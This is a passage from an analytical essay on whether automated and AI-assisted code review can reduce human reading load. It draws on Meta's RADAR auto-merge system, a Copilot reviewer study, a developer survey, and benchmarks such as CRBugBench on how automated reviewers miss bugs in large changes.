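4. A language model reads the code. It must place every edit in a safe category with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of a bug, a security problem or complicated logic disqualifies the change.
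5. Deterministic checks, which apply fixed rules instead of a model's judgement, validate the result.
6. If the change passes, it can merge without waiting for a reviewer. Otherwise it goes to a person.

Changes from an approved fixed-rule program skip the risk score and the language model. Each organisation within Meta can set its own thresholds, and one has effectively switched off the risk score for automated changes.

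Under RADAR, automated changes merge after a delay, during which a person can still reject them. A developer can merge her own change as soon as it passes, but unless it also meets a stricter standard, a colleague must still review it afterwards, so RADAR only postpones the human review.

### Why RADAR's changes cause few incidents

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. The changes it reviewed had one third the revert rate of other changes and one fiftieth the incident rate. But RADAR picks changes that look safe, which would probably have caused few incidents no matter who reviewed them.

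Sorting changes by risk can produce a large difference in incident rates on its own. In an example from Adams and colleagues, the risk score flags the riskiest 10% of changes, which include 60% of those that cause incidents. If 100 out of 10,000 changes cause an incident, the 1,000 flagged changes include 60 of them, a rate of 6%, while the other 9,000 include 40, a rate of 0.44%. The flagged changes are then over 13 times as likely to cause an incident, even if reviewers treat both groups identically. RADAR often selects from a much safer group than the least risky 90% and also applies its eligibility rules, so sorting could account for most of the fiftyfold difference.

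The way Meta counted may also lower RADAR's incident and revert rates. The rates cover all the changes that RADAR reviewed, including about 200,000 that it didn't merge. If some of those were never merged, they couldn't have caused an incident or needed reverting.

A fairer test would take changes that RADAR is ready to approve and send a random half to human reviewers. Meta hasn't reported such a test, but its experts examined all the incidents and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. This conclusion is more relevant than the ratios, although it was made in hindsight and doesn't cover problems that never cause an incident, such as duplicated code.

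The evidence for relaxing the risk threshold is weaker still. Meta raised it from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, after which RADAR approved about 60% of eligible changes. Adams and colleagues write that safety did not suffer, but they give only one revert ratio and one incident ratio for the whole rollout, so readers can't tell whether the additional changes were riskier.

The results also don't show how much reading RADAR saves, because they count changes, not lines. At the company that He and colleagues studied, a system that approved the smaller half of all changes would remove 50% of the reviews but at most about 10% of the reading. Some of the clean-up changes that RADAR merges might also never have been made if a person had needed to read each one.

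### AI reviewers that leave the decision to a person

Many teams let an AI reviewer comment on changes but still require a person to decide whether to accept them. This reduces how much people must review only if they then read less of the code.

In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) studied the AI reviewer that GitHub added to its Copilot assistant in February 2025. They compared 689 maintainers of open-source Python projects who used it with 1,902 who didn't, month by month until February 2026. After adoption, maintainers reviewed an estimated 10% more pull requests than they would have otherwise, with 14% more comments on each. Pull requests from human accounts jumped in the first month and later fell below the comparison group's level, while those from automated accounts kept growing.

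More pull requests don't necessarily mean more lines. Over the whole period, maintainers received about 8% more pull requests from people, but these added 14% fewer lines each. Multiplying the two gives roughly 7% fewer human-written lines, although such averages don't give reliable totals. Automated accounts submitted slightly more and slightly larger pull requests. Most of these accounts were rule-based programs that do tasks such as updating dependencies, so the study provides little evidence about coding agents.

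Maintainers also chose when to start using Copilot's reviewer. If they started then because they expected a busy period, some of the extra work the study found would be due to the busy period rather than the tool.

Pull requests of average size merged faster with Copilot's review; at any given moment, their merge rate was about 16% higher. This advantage shrank by only about 2% with each doubling of the added lines. If that trend continued, the advantage would disappear at around 130 times the average size. Size therefore made little difference to the time saved. Faster merging is not evidence that anyone found more defects.

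In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational company and then surveyed 2,590. More than three times as many respondents agreed as disagreed that keeping up with reviews was difficult. The median respondent reviewed for 6 to 10 hours a week, two to three times the Google average from a decade earlier, although the survey went only to people who had recently commented on a change.

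Respondents who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't (a correlation of 0.16). The tools did not necessarily make matters worse, because the busiest people may be the most likely to adopt AI, which could hide a real benefit. One interviewee, for example, had built his review agent because reviews threatened to fill his whole working day. Most respondents thought AI had made their reviews faster (68%) and better (78%). But 82% had already used AI for review, and the company's reviewers were still struggling to keep up.

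In an experiment cited in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026), reviewers who received AI help found more minor problems but no more serious ones. According to another summary of the experiment, the help didn't save them time either. The experiment dates from 2025 or earlier, and newer models find considerably more bugs, but a reviewer who must check the AI's comments as well as the code still has more to read.

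### Moving work to the author

Newman and colleagues also asked which practices, apart from AI tools, had helped most with review. Respondents could rank up to two practices first, from those they had used or seen others use. The table shows a selection.

| Practice | Had used or seen it | Chose it as most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
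| Authors explain the purpose of the change and their decisions | 36% | 26% |
| The team writes down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
| Management encourages or rewards reviewing | 27% | 16% |
| Changes must be ready before anyone requests a review | 41% | 15% |
| The team assigns more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% |
| The team blocks changes above a certain size or complexity | 18% | 11% |

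The last column favours common practices, because respondents could choose only practices they had encountered. Among those who had encountered each practice, roughly six in ten chose size or complexity limits, almost the same share as for self-review, while about a third chose extra people or hours. Limits may therefore be more useful than their low position suggests. Oversized changes were the most frequent complaint on the survey's list, and 47% of respondents met them in at least half of their reviews. But these are opinions, and the survey didn't measure whether any practice led reviewers to find more defects.

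When authors review their own changes first, fewer defects reach the reviewer, but the reviewer has fewer lines to read only if the author also removes code. Cutting 500 unnecessary lines from a 2,000-line change saves the reviewer two and a half hours at 200 LOC an hour, and leaves less code to maintain.

Over half of the reviewers at the company also said they had become more selective about what they looked at within a change, and 36% adjusted their attention to the risk. This is the same idea as RADAR, but each reviewer does the sorting mentally and leaves no record of what she skipped. This sorting has also become harder to do well. Reviewers used to look less closely at changes from colleagues who usually wrote sound code, but one interviewee said that every change now needs the scrutiny he would give an intern's.

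### Whether automated reviewers miss more in large changes

If software checks the lines that people no longer read, the share of defects it finds matters. An automated reviewer doesn't get tired and isn't limited by working hours, so it might handle large changes better than people do.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested automated reviewers on CRBugBench, a set of 1,000 past changes from 98 open-source projects. Each change contained a bug that people had confirmed and fixed, half during review and half after merging. The best automated reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, identified 72% of the bugs within its first five comments. It found 80% of those human reviewers had caught and 64% of those they had missed.

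Automated reviewers missed more bugs in larger changes. An increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of the number of changed lines cut the odds of finding the bug by 41%, which would lower a 70% chance of detection to about 58%. Each additional type of material in the change, such as tests or configuration files, cut the odds by a further 20%. These estimates account for the kind of bug, its severity and whether it was visible in the changed lines.

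This is better evidence than the Cisco chart because every change contained a known bug. But large changes may also contain other bugs, and a reviewer whose first five comments were about those could appear to have failed.

The automated reviewers opened the file containing the bug in 96% of runs but identified the bug in only 56%. Most of the bugs they missed were therefore in files they had opened, whereas a person who runs out of time may never reach the right file. More computing time helped, and a team can buy that much more easily than more of people's time. When the researchers raised one small model's effort setting from lowest to highest, the share of bugs it found rose from about 36% to 57%, at 23 times the cost.

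Other benchmarks point the same way, with less precise measures.

- *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested five language models on 150 samples. Their F1 score was 15 times lower on large changes than on small ones. F1 combines the share of problems found with the share of comments that are correct, so the drop could partly come from false alarms.
- *SWR-Bench* (2025) found that tools identified a much smaller share of the problems in pull requests that had more of them, while the accuracy of their comments held steady. A tool that writes about five comments whatever it is reviewing would produce this pattern. It could find all of 5 problems but at most a quarter of 20.
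- Kumar (2026), in *SWE-PRBench*, found that all eight models he tested did worse when they received more background information. This concerns the length of the input, not the size of the change, but it suggests that extra text can distract a model even when it is relevant.

None of these studies compared whole and split versions of the same change. Yang and colleagues recommend separating unrelated edits, which fits their results. But automated reviewers were much better at finding bugs visible in the changed lines. If a split puts a faulty function in one change and the code that exposes the fault in another, the bug could be harder to find.

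An automated reviewer can also rely too heavily on written explanations of the code. In one task from Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model accepted a faulty condition because the code comment and the text of the pull request both described what it was supposed to do.

The automated reviewers scored up to 25.5% lower on 800 further tasks from two large company codebases. Fewer of the bugs in these tasks were visible in the changed lines. Yang and colleagues conclude that their evidence supports merging without human review only for narrow changes where a mistake would do little harm. A team that follows this advice will still have people review most of the large changes, and therefore most of the lines.

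### Fewer lines at a safer speed

Suppose a team receives 3,000 lines a week containing 60 defects and has five hours to review them. Its reviewers can read everything at 600 lines an hour, or read 1,000 lines at 200 lines an hour and leave the rest to software. The table assumes they find half the defects at the slower speed and uses Paulk's equation for the faster one. It excludes defects found by an automated reviewer, which could check all 3,000 lines in either case.

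| What people read | Defects in those lines | Found by people | Missed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,000 lines, quickly | 60 | 22 to 26 | 34 to 38 |
| 1,000 lines chosen at random | 20 | 10 | 50 |
| The riskiest 1,000 lines, if they hold two thirds of the defects | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| The riskiest 1,000 lines, if they hold 90% of the defects | 54 | 27 | 33 |

By this estimate, the team finds more defects by reading less only if the third of the lines selected using the risk score contains roughly three quarters or more of the defects, which is a demanding requirement. In Meta's example, the riskiest 10% of changes included 60% of the changes that caused incidents, but that 10% may also have contained far more than 10% of the lines.

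The case for reading fewer lines is much stronger if reviewers find defects at a constant hourly rate, as Smart Bear reported from Cisco. Reading all 3,000 lines in five hours would then find only 10 defects, no more than reading a random third of the lines slowly. Any method of choosing lines that was better than random would therefore find more defects.

The count also gives every defect equal weight. Meta trained its score to predict incidents, so a team using such a score might miss more defects in total and still have fewer outages. But it would probably lose other benefits of review. In CRBugBench, people were better than automated reviewers at catching maintainability problems, which rarely cause an incident that would alert anyone to bad sorting. Reviewers also learn the code by reading it. One developer whom Newman and colleagues interviewed was reluctant to fully automate his reviews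 because they were his main way of knowing what was happening in the product.

A team can check its sorting by having people carefully review a random sample of the changes that software has approved. In the example, 5% of the 2,000 unread lines is 100 lines, which takes half an hour a week to review. If reviewers find as many defects per line in the sample as in the code sent to them because of its score, the score isn't separating risky code from safe code. The sample has to be random because people tend to pick changes that already look suspicious.
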